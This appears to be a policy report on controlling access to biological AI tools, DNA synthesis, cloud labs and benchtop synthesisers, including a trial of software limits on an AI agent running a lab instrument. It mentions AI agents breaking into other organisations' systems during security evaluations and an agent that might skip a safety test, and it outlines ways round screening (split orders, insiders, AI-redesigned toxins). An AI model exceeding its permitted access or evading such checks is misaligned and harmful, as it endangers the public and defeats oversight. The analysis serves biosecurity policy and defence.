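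OpenAI decides who gets access, and under the general-model terms it can suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, applicants with questions about a decision should follow the instructions in their notice or contact customer support. None of these documents mentions an independent appeal or gives the number of applicants refused or cases of misuse found. *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company uses "high-precision flags" for signs of bioweapons work. High precision means few false alarms, but it often means missing more real cases. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of reported misuse means that nobody attempted it or that OpenAI failed to detect it.

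Anthropic sells one model under two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that prevent certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. The practice dates from June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 routed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, in collaboration with the US government. Biologists get access through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, according to a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

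OpenAI similarly restricted its GPT-6 Astra model in September, after rating it the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

A developer can sell a public version of a model with filters that block the riskiest uses, and a less restricted version to vetted users. This lets most customers benefit from the model, but anyone who got past the filters could gain much of what the vetted users have without an identity check.

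### What the law could add

All these schemes are company policies, which a company can relax at any time and its competitors need not adopt. A licence required by law would bind every provider it covered, and legislators could attach penalties and a right of appeal.

The United States already controls access to some dangerous pathogens in roughly this way through the Federal Select Agent Program, which Feldman and colleagues use as a model. Federal law determines which organisms the program covers and which people it bars. Laboratories must register, appoint a responsible official and put staff through a federal security assessment before letting them work with the organisms. A similar system for AI would need a list of regulated models, which would probably go out of date much faster than a list of pathogens.

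Feldman and colleagues suggest several ways to control access to biological AI tools. In the least demanding, US funding agencies could make grants conditional on institutions vetting the staff who use these tools. This probably wouldn't need new legislation, but it would miss people with no federal funding. Export controls or funding conditions could also keep the most capable biological design models under hosted access, which Feldman and colleagues expect to slow the models' spread but not stop it. The most demanding option, and the closest to a true licence, is a government registry of high-risk models, with federal officials helping to vet each researcher who wants to use them. They expect the registry to be the hardest option to set up, because it would need dedicated funding and permanent staff.

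Other proposals put the duty on AI developers or on the companies that rent out computing power. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would have developers tell the government what biological data they trained on, how they check users who want risky capabilities, and how they would respond to misuse. This would give officials information without requiring anyone to get permission. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would require computing companies to verify customers who buy large amounts of advanced AI computing. The government could make these companies report high-risk customers and refuse service to some of them. The scheme targets people who train powerful models, so it would do little about a customer who pays to use a finished research agent.

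### Getting around the checks

An insider has already passed the identity check. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and someone in his position would probably have qualified for access under any of these schemes. Monitoring might catch an insider whose work departs from its stated purpose, but a careful one could choose a purpose that explains the suspicious activity. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this problem. They also expect that well-resourced states could set up front institutions.

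Stolen accounts become a bigger problem as a scheme grows. Suppose each account has a one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year. With 500 accounts, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5 per cent, and with 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. The risk of mass killing is much lower than these figures because most thieves would have no interest in it. Still, a company will find it harder to keep out unauthorised users as it adds customers.

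A user could also divide a project into tasks that look harmless on their own. Long-term monitoring may connect the tasks if they all come from one account, but a host cannot normally see what the same person asks a competitor's model. The proposed shared lists would name only people whom some host had already caught. To detect projects split across hosts, the hosts would have to pool the records of ordinary users, which would reduce privacy much more than sharing those lists.

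Open-weight models are a more basic limit. If a comparable model is free to download, an attacker does not need to deceive anyone, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme does not work in that case. How long a restriction stays useful therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones.

All these checks assume that the approved user controls the agent. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility of an agent skipping a safety test to save time and going straight to animal experiments. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. Better customer identity checks would not have prevented these break-ins. The agent itself needs limits, such as human approval before it spends money, contacts an outside service or starts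 an experiment.

Tiered access is most useful against people with little technical skill and no institution behind them. Righetti expects these people to gain the most from AI help, so stopping them could be quite valuable. Tiered access protects much less against capable organisations, which are the more likely source of an attack as long as carrying one out still takes many difficult steps.

### Who is left outside

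Every check also turns away people who mean no harm. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and ten of them are malicious. A check that rejected 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 3 per cent of the honest ones would turn away nine malicious people and about 3,000 honest ones. That could be justified if one of the nine would have started an epidemic, but the honest people turned away would have reason to want a way to appeal.

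The mistakes would affect some institutions more than others. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a human, rather than automated checks, to decide. However, a hosted tool can reach more scientists than a free download, because the host supplies the computing power and users need less technical skill. A lenient API scheme could therefore widen access in practice, if someone pays to run it.

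OpenAI's biology programmes approve organisations and academic labs, which is a problem for independent researchers. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, and suggest that a third party could vet small companies for a fee. But a sponsor's standing would suffer if the outsider misused the tool, so it has reason to turn down strangers. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This seems unfair, because the institution may have refused only to avoid the paperwork.

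Access also depends on where a scientist works. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only in the United States, and the special plan for academic labs still covers only US universities. Academics elsewhere have to go through an institution with a business agreement. Moving control to a government would not necessarily help them. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government.

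Users also give up some confidentiality. The host may learn what a laboratory is working on long before it publishes, and records that help catch an attacker could also expose politically unpopular research. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. OpenAI does not train on its enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically stop the company from retaining data. The enterprise privacy arrangements also do not automatically apply to the academic plan.

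Vetting customers more thoroughly before granting access can reduce the need to monitor them afterward. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, who have passed an additional review to use more powerful models. A laboratory that passes the additional review may therefore keep more of its work private, which is another advantage for institutions that already have compliance staff.

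## Can companies that run experiments check who their customers are?

Someone with a dangerous biological design from an AI system still needs materials, equipment and a place to work before they can turn it into a toxin or an organism. Most people would have to buy some of these from a company. The company can check the customer and the order no matter which AI model produced the design, so these checks work even when anyone can download the model's weights.

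### Why DNA suppliers matter

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, without a sample of the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to this experiment. By the mid-2000s DNA companies could voluntarily use screening software. The US health department later warned, in guidance printed in the Federal Register (2023), that people who want to do harm no longer need direct access to a natural pathogen or its genetic material.

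According to a California Legislature analysis, the cosponsors of a state screening bill argue that the Aum Shinrikyo cult's biological programme failed partly because its members had to collect samples from nature, and that DNA synthesis removes this barrier. They also cite an illegal laboratory that local authorities discovered in Reedley, California, in 2023, where the operators were storing HIV, malaria and the virus that causes COVID-19. This second case is weaker support for DNA screening, because someone who already has a pathogen does not need to order its DNA.

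### How a DNA company handles an order

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework defined a stretch of DNA as a "sequence of concern" if its closest match came from a regulated organism or toxin. It exempted stretches that also occur in an unregulated organism, since related organisms share many harmless genes.

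The company makes the DNA if the software finds no match, but a specialist usually has to review any match it does find. The 2010 federal guidance called for checking only the closest match. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, had a person assess the whole list of matches.

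The supplier then investigates the researcher, the university and the intended use. Jason Gammack, the head of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He concedes that deciding who has a legitimate reason to buy a sequence of concern can be subjective, and he wants standards that an auditor could check. The vaccine researcher would probably get the gene after some delay, but someone whose employer had never heard of the project should not get it.

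Federal guidance also asks everyone involved to keep records when such a sequence changes hands, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness office. Records and reports matter because a refused customer can try another supplier. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order. If refusals go unreported, a buyer who tries up to ten suppliers has a 65 per cent chance of finding one that misses the order. If suppliers report every refusal to the police, the first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of producing a warning.

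### When the order is a whole experiment

Unlike a DNA company, which has to judge one ingredient, a cloud lab has to judge what the customer will do with the ingredients. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), follow a job from start to finish.

The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the lab's software. They may mail samples to the lab or use its stock of standard materials. While the machines work, they can often watch the data arrive and change the instructions. The lab then sends back the results and sometimes a physical product.

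A check at the start would miss any change the customer makes later, and the company may learn little about an experiment's purpose from its steps. Suppose a customer asks which of 200 versions of a protein best survives heat. The experiment could be the same whether the protein is a detergent enzyme or a toxin. Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs for a cloud lab beyond listed chemicals, pathogens and toxins, especially when the work is meant to develop something new. Lists have this same weakness against destructive discovery, and here a company has to deal with it during routine business.

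They also question whether know-your-customer rules can reasonably apply to cloud labs, because it is unclear how well a lab could verify a customer's affiliation. They think such checks would usually hinder a non-state group more than a state, which could hide its work behind a real university or research institute.

Governments have traditionally relied on export controls to keep weapons-related goods and knowledge out of the wrong hands, and these controls fit cloud labs poorly:

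- If a customer posts a listed pathogen to a lab abroad, the shipment may need a licence. If the lab uses its own materials and returns only data, officials have no package to inspect.
- Technical data can also need a licence, but exemptions cover basic scientific research, and much of what a cloud lab produces could qualify.
- Customers usually run the lab's software through a website without receiving a copy. States disagree about whether giving someone access in this way counts as an export.
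- In many states prosecutors must prove intent. That could be difficult when a customer wrote the instructions and machines carried them out.

An automated lab's computers record every action along with all the data, so an investigator can reconstruct a suspicious experiment in more detail than a paper notebook would usually allow. But these records are most useful after somebody has become suspicious.

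Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud lab could help a customer develop and test a weapon, but the customer would still have to produce the agent in quantity and find a way to spread it. Trying to make large amounts at the lab would increase the chance of detection. Customers also need laboratory experience to set up a good experiment and understand why it failed. Cloud-lab checks are therefore mostly a safeguard for the future, when AI research agents may supply more of that experience.

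Some cloud labs have begun to screen the experiments that customers request, but each can set its own rules. In 2024, Lee and Del Castello of RAND, an American research organisation, called for standard biosecurity measures across the industry. One proposal is a cloud-lab security consortium modelled on the DNA companies' group. Its members would agree on how to check customers and experiments, and could warn one another about suspicious requests. RAND's April 2025 survey of the field, by Lee and colleagues, covered only 15 organisations. An agreement among so few would be easier to reach than one across the whole biotechnology industry, but it would become less useful if ordinary laboratories can soon automate their own equipment.

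Firms could also refuse to join a voluntary consortium, as they can in the DNA industry. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, recently started a programme on automated labs, contract research companies and suppliers of physical biological materials. It also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That would make any one check less critical, because a suspicious order at one kind of company could prompt a closer look at another.

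### The rules in the United States

Until 5 November 2026, the federal rules on DNA orders came from the 2024 framework, which made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. A presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the whole framework. The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to start looking for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had still not issued the promised guidance on how to do this. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November.

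*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a new policy under which anyone who receives federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for themselves. Recipients must also buy any new machine for making DNA in their own laboratory from a certified supplier.

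A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution. But a company or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI points out that a future administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

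| Measure | Whom it covers | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued on 5 November; in full force from October 2027 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Companies that make synthetic genes, whoever their customers are | Before the Senate |
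| H.R. 10197 | DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Before the House of Representatives |
| AB 1864 | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines in California | Became law on 30 September |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also give NIST a place to test new safeguards. The House bill was introduced in August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early next year.

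California has acted sooner, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The version that legislators considered in June required companies to follow the 2024 federal framework. Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). That version has two weaknesses: the federal government has since replaced the framework, and a company might treat so small a penalty as a business expense.

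An open letter in June called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA companies, according to FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). In a letter to the White House science office, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the signatories' warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode.

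Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest. Gammack, who signed, says that responsible suppliers lose orders to companies that skip the checks, and a legal duty would end that disadvantage. AI companies may support screening because somebody else does the work. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends DNA screening partly because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, with little on AI developers. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but AI companies' support for DNA screening is weak evidence that they would accept strict limits on their own products.

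### How well does screening work?

The Guardian showed in 2006 that a journalist could buy a short piece of the smallpox genome by post. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt (2024) reported in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* that 36 of the 38 suppliers they tested sent them pieces of a dangerous virus. The team was deliberately trying to get past the checks, so the result shows how suppliers cope with a skilled adversary, and a careless amateur might have less success. The pieces were harmless on their own, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill.

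Even so, with a miss rate of about 95 per cent, voluntary screening at the time gave little protection against knowledgeable attackers. Monrad and colleagues have set targets for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and public statements to make it hard for bad actors to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That would make the remaining gaps harder to exploit, but it would also limit what the public can learn about individual companies' performance.

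AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in a Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, and ran them through four screening programs. Two programs did fairly well, and one missed most of the variants. The developers of three of the programs then updated their software. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that the team judged most likely to keep working.

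Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers worked only on computers and did not establish that any variant would be dangerous. The remaining 3 per cent is therefore not the chance of a successful attack. The article concludes that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. Monrad and colleagues add that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are repaired further, and that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own.

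The repairs still start from known dangerous proteins. A more ambitious approach is to screen by function, which means predicting what a sequence would do in a living thing. This could catch a toxin that looks like nothing on the list and avoid flagging harmless genes just because they come from a dangerous organism. The 2023 federal guidance recommended moving toward this approach as scientists verified what more sequences do.

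For most new designs, though, nobody has that knowledge yet. A functional screen can recognise a new way of causing a known harm, such as blocking a nerve signal, but it may miss a kind of harm that biologists haven't described. It will also find the same useful property in medicines and poisons, so a person will still have to ask why the customer wants the design. Better software makes the customer check more important, because it will flag orders that can't be judged by comparing them with a list.

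### What the money-laundering rules suggest

Banks have applied know-your-customer rules for decades, so their record is the nearest thing to a large trial of customer checks. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimates that these rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their proceeds worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. In *Does crime still pay?* (2016), Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU finally confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits.

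Nobody has a good count of the honest customers banks turn away, but the Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banking. The most common problems were delayed transfers and extra demands for documents, and some non-profits lost their accounts. A bank may find it safer to refuse a small charity than to investigate it, because it earns little from the charity and fears a large fine for one bad customer.

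Defenders of DNA screening can reply that stopping a few rare orders differs from stopping a vast flow of criminal money. Unlike laundered money, an order for a dangerous gene contains evidence of what it is. Criminals also launder money every day, whereas very few people will ever try to buy the ingredients of a biological weapon, so a supplier can spend hours on each serious alarm. A regulator can also measure DNA screening directly by sending dangerous test orders and counting how many get through.

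The amount of money recovered understates what banking rules achieve, since it leaves out crimes that people did not commit because they could not hide the proceeds.

The comparison with banks is also less comforting because a single missed DNA order could lead to a catastrophe, whereas a bank that misses most criminal payments still does some good by catching the rest.

The reply is also much weaker for cloud labs. Most of the experiments they run will look ordinary, as most payments do, and the lab cannot see the facts that would reveal their purpose. A cloud lab that copied the banks' methods could end up, as the banks did, with a great deal of paperwork, many refused customers and few dangerous ones caught. It would do better to check closely only the small share of jobs that involve listed materials or work on pathogens and toxins, and to accept that it will miss some dangerous jobs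 outside that group.

### Who bears the cost?

The cost of checking gene orders is not falling with the cost of making genes. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that a near match can require a highly paid employee to find out what the sequence is and whether the customer is allowed to have it. A large supplier can spread such costs over many orders. A small one may have to raise its prices or leave the market, which would increase the market share of the large companies now asking for regulation. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, among the risks of screening policy.

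Esvelt expects the November policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers too, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on experts' reactions. Because one researcher's violation can count against everyone at the institution, cautious administrators may forbid purchases that the policy allows. A large university can hire someone to handle compliance, but a small college or start-up may drop the project.

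Checks that depend on affiliation are hardest on amateur biologists. Many work in community laboratories or at home, and an honest amateur may have no employer, biosafety committee or publication record to show a supplier. The November policy does not cover people without federal funding, but a supplier that screens everyone the same way could still refuse them. If Congress extends the duty to all orders, it could also require suppliers to accept other evidence, such as a reference from a community laboratory, and to explain refusals. The problem is worse for cloud labs, because they are most useful to people who cannot afford their own equipment.

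Commercial customers worry about secrecy. A DNA order can reveal what a company is developing before it has applied for a patent, and under the new policy the supplier must keep records for at least eight years. Verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a false alarm could put confidential research in law enforcement records. A cloud lab holds even more information, including the full plan and all the results, even the failures. Brockmann and colleagues warn that hackers could target this data. Encrypted screening might let a supplier check an order without revealing the sequence to the screening company, but it would not hide an experiment from the laboratory that runs it.

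According to 王, Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She notes that the November policy covers only new synthesis machines, so people could still misuse the many already in use. She adds that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

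## Can safeguards be built into laboratory machines?

DNA suppliers can check only the orders they receive. A laboratory with a benchtop DNA synthesiser, which makes custom DNA from a computer file, can produce its own without placing an order. Manufacturers could build checks into these machines and into the robots and instruments that AI agents operate.

### What a benchtop synthesiser does

The user enters a DNA sequence into a benchtop DNA synthesizer's computer, and a liquid-handling unit adds the chemical letters in the right order. Machines based on ordinary chemistry have been on sale since the 1980s and make only short strands. Newer ones use enzymes, which may make fewer mistakes. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that even the enzyme-based machine then on sale, which cost nearly $300,000, made strands much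 shorter than most genes.

In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a 2023 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and Christopher Isaac expected that within two to five years machines would be able to make gene-length DNA. Forecasters whom IFP consulted later gave a central estimate of September 2028 for a machine that can make strands several thousand letters long. They expected only about 54 such machines to be sold worldwide by 2030, with a middle range of 11 to 172. Mail-order suppliers already sell DNA at or below cost, so many laboratories will have little reason to buy a machine. If sales are that low, a maker could keep track of every machine it sells.

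When a laboratory orders DNA from a supplier, the supplier sees every sequence. If the laboratory buys a synthesiser instead, it can make DNA without anyone outside knowing the sequences, and the machine's manufacturer may hear from it only about repairs and refills.

### The safeguards and what they depend on

Screening software can run on the machine or on a server elsewhere. Running it on the machine keeps the laboratory's designs private, works where security rules forbid an internet connection and gives hackers less to attack. But the list of dangerous sequences changes, and an offline machine would keep using an old list. IFP also objects that an offline machine can only block the job. Nobody learns of the attempt, so the user can keep trying. An offline machine also cannot detect a project that someone has split across several machines.

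IFP describes a compromise that SecureDNA, a non-profit that provides screening software, has installed on benchtop machines. The user submits the sequence to a central server from an online computer. If the sequence passes, the server issues a digital certificate for that sequence alone, and the user carries it to the offline machine on a hardware token. The machine will not make the DNA without the certificate.

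Offline screening may also improve. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its AI model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired story summarised by Homeland Security Newswire. Even if independent tests confirm this, an offline machine still could not alert anyone.

Individual logins can keep out people the laboratory has not approved, and they link each job to a name. They depend on colleagues not sharing passwords, which is hard to ensure when a dozen people use the same machine.

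Safeguards need to resist tampering because an owner can work on the machine in private for as long as they like. According to IFP, machines that move liquids through a sealed chip are generally harder to tamper with than open liquid-handling robots. A maker could also design the machine to shut down when someone opens the case, but that would hinder legitimate repairs.

A log of every job can deter insiders and help investigators. It is much more useful if the machine regularly sends a copy elsewhere, because an owner can destroy a log that exists only in the laboratory.

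A maker that controls the supply of reagents, the chemicals and enzymes its machines consume, can check its customers repeatedly. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), the 2024 federal framework called for makers to sell reagents designed solely for their machines only to legitimate customers, including those who had bought a machine before the framework existed. This works as long as nobody else sells a substitute. It would do little about older chemical machines, which use common laboratory supplies.

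Makers can also vet the buyer at the first sale. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a duty to report suspicious equipment orders, and the framework asked makers to track machines that passed to new users. A seller may not bother or want to tell the maker about a resale. Requiring the new owner to register before the machine will run again would make resale checks depend less on the seller's honesty.

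### What American rules require of makers

Before November, makers had few binding duties. The US health department's guidance only recommended that they check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers, according to ASPR. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the 2024 framework imposed no requirements on makers or customers outside federally funded research.

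The policy of 5 November also requires synthesisers sold to federally funded laboratories to block any job that a NIST-verified screener has not authorised. NTI adds that limited offline use must meet NIST-verified conditions. Private buyers can still choose a machine without these safeguards. The government encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but 王 reports that it does not require this.

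California's AB 1864 already covers makers of benchtop machines and DNA suppliers. In Congress, the main Senate bill, S. 3741, would back its screening duties with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants the final law to cover benchtop makers and resellers too, including their sales to foreign customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already asked for clearer legal authority over benchtop machines in its 2025 *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*.

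Export controls also apply to synthesisers designed to make longer strands. The United States lists them, as does the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on goods that could help make chemical and biological weapons. These controls do not cover domestic sales, and IFP reports violations involving benchtop machines.

### Limits on instruments that AI agents operate

The safeguards on a synthesiser mainly restrain its human user. A laboratory that lets an AI agent run its instruments also needs to restrain the agent.

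*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of doing this in a Toronto chemistry laboratory. Chemists prepared a plate with 28 small wells, most containing a different recipe for making a dye. The agent operated an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. It chose the order for measuring the wells, interpreted the results and ranked the recipes.

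The agent first drafted a plan that set out the goal, the measurement method, the wells it could use and the maximum number of measurements. A researcher approved the plan once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. Software then checked each request against the plan, and a program on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was free. The agent had no other way to use the instrument. It could not approve its own plan, exceed the measurement limit, delete records or alter the log of its actions. An emergency stop could block further requests but would not interrupt a measurement already under way.

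During the trial the agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or delayed 12 of them, mostly because of routine problems such as duplicate requests or a full queue. In one case the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on its permission to act. The software blocked the request, and the agent asked the researcher to turn the permission on. The agent later worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, so the limits did not require constant supervision.

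The trial also exposed a weakness in how the limits were protected. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher wanted every well measured, but the software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the team raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30 by editing the database directly. The change was harmless, but a person with the same access could presumably change other limits too, and perhaps the log.

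Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial. The checks tested only whether a request fitted the plan, so they would have allowed the agent to make something lethal if a researcher had approved the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before anyone approves a plan. The current design protects a well-meaning laboratory from its agent but would not stop a malicious laboratory from harming the public.

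Limits on how many tests a machine can run are especially relevant to destructive discovery because they can slow a search even if no one recognises what it might find. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that physical testing will remain scarce even as generating ideas becomes almost free, so a cap on tests would limit the part of research that AI speeds up least.

A tight measurement budget may also hinder honest researchers less than they would expect. Liu and colleagues replayed the experiment using stored data and different budgets. The agent found the best recipe every time it had at least eight measurements, typically on about the seventh. In a single run with a budget large enough to measure all 28 wells, it worked through them in order and reached the best one only on the 21st. These results come from one plate and one AI model, with at most three runs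 at each budget, so they may not apply to other experiments.

Much larger projects would be harder to supervise. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran their 36,000 tests in six rounds, according to Hindustan Times. Approving each round would have taken only six decisions, but each would have covered about 6,000 mixtures. Nobody could read that many recipes carefully, so the approver would have to rely on software or on trust. A limit on the number of tests would also restrict a search for a medicine as much as an equally large search for a poison.

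### Copiers, nuclear weapons and 3D printers

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. Central banks print special marks on their notes, and makers of copiers and image-editing software have voluntarily added programs that detect protected notes. This probably prevents much casual copying, but it has not stopped people from printing money at home. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that inkjet and laser printers had produced nearly 60 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States the previous year, up from less than 1 per cent in 1995. These figures do not show how much more counterfeiting there would have been without the detection programs.

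In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces. Nobody is known to have set off one of these weapons without permission, but there is no public record of anyone stealing one and trying, so it is hard to say how much the locks helped. Owners can also undermine their own locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had for years set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

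Attempts to keep 3D printers from making guns have achieved much less. In 2013 the group Defense Distributed published plans for a printable pistol, and Forbes reported that people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. A Danish company, Create it REAL, announced software that year to recognise and block gun parts, but it did not become standard. Gun parts vary in shape and can resemble harmless objects. Hobbyists can also build printers from published designs and run their own software on them.

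| Machine | Makers | What the machine has to recognise | Parts that are hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour copier | A limited number of large companies | A mark that central banks put there on purpose | The scanning and printing hardware |
| Nuclear weapon | A few governments | The correct code | Nearly everything |
| 3D printer | Many companies, plus hobbyists | Any shape that could be part of a gun | Very few |
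| Newer DNA synthesiser | A few companies | A valid authorisation for the job | Special enzymes and reagents |
| General laboratory robot | Many companies | A harmful experiment, or a request outside the approved plan | Few |

A nuclear lock has an easier task than gun-blocking software because it only checks a code and does not have to judge whether using the weapon would be right. The November policy makes the synthesiser's task similarly simple. The machine checks for an authorisation, and the screener makes the difficult judgement. The screener can also update its methods without every machine being replaced. But it may not recognise a danger that nobody has discovered yet, and would then issue a valid authorisation for a harmful design.

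General-purpose laboratory robots are closer to 3D printers. As in a cloud lab, the same steps can serve harmless and harmful experiments, and a laboratory can buy robots from many companies. Anthropic's shared specification for connecting laboratory instruments to AI agents may also help laboratories assemble their own systems. The limits would then have to be in the control software that each laboratory chooses and runs.

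Success also depends on whether the owner wants the safeguard. A government wants to stop others from using its nuclear weapons, and a university has a similar reason to stop its staff and AI agents from misusing a synthesiser. A group that buys a synthesiser to make a weapon has a strong reason to defeat the safeguards, and a capable state could build its own machine. Built-in safeguards are therefore likely to be most useful against insiders and out-of-control AI agents in laboratories whose owners want to prevent misuse.

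### Old machines, repairs and offline work

The older synthesisers that laboratories already own make only short strands, so the urgent task is to build safeguards into more capable machines before they become common. Buying back the most capable existing machines would also help, and should be affordable if there are as few of them as the forecasters expect.

Some people may build their own equipment. IFP describes the enzyme-based machine on sale in 2024 as effectively a modified liquid-handling robot that used the manufacturer's own reagents. Liquid-handling robots have many ordinary uses, so restricting them would burden many laboratories. Checks on the special reagents would affect fewer people and might also cover home-built machines that depend on them.

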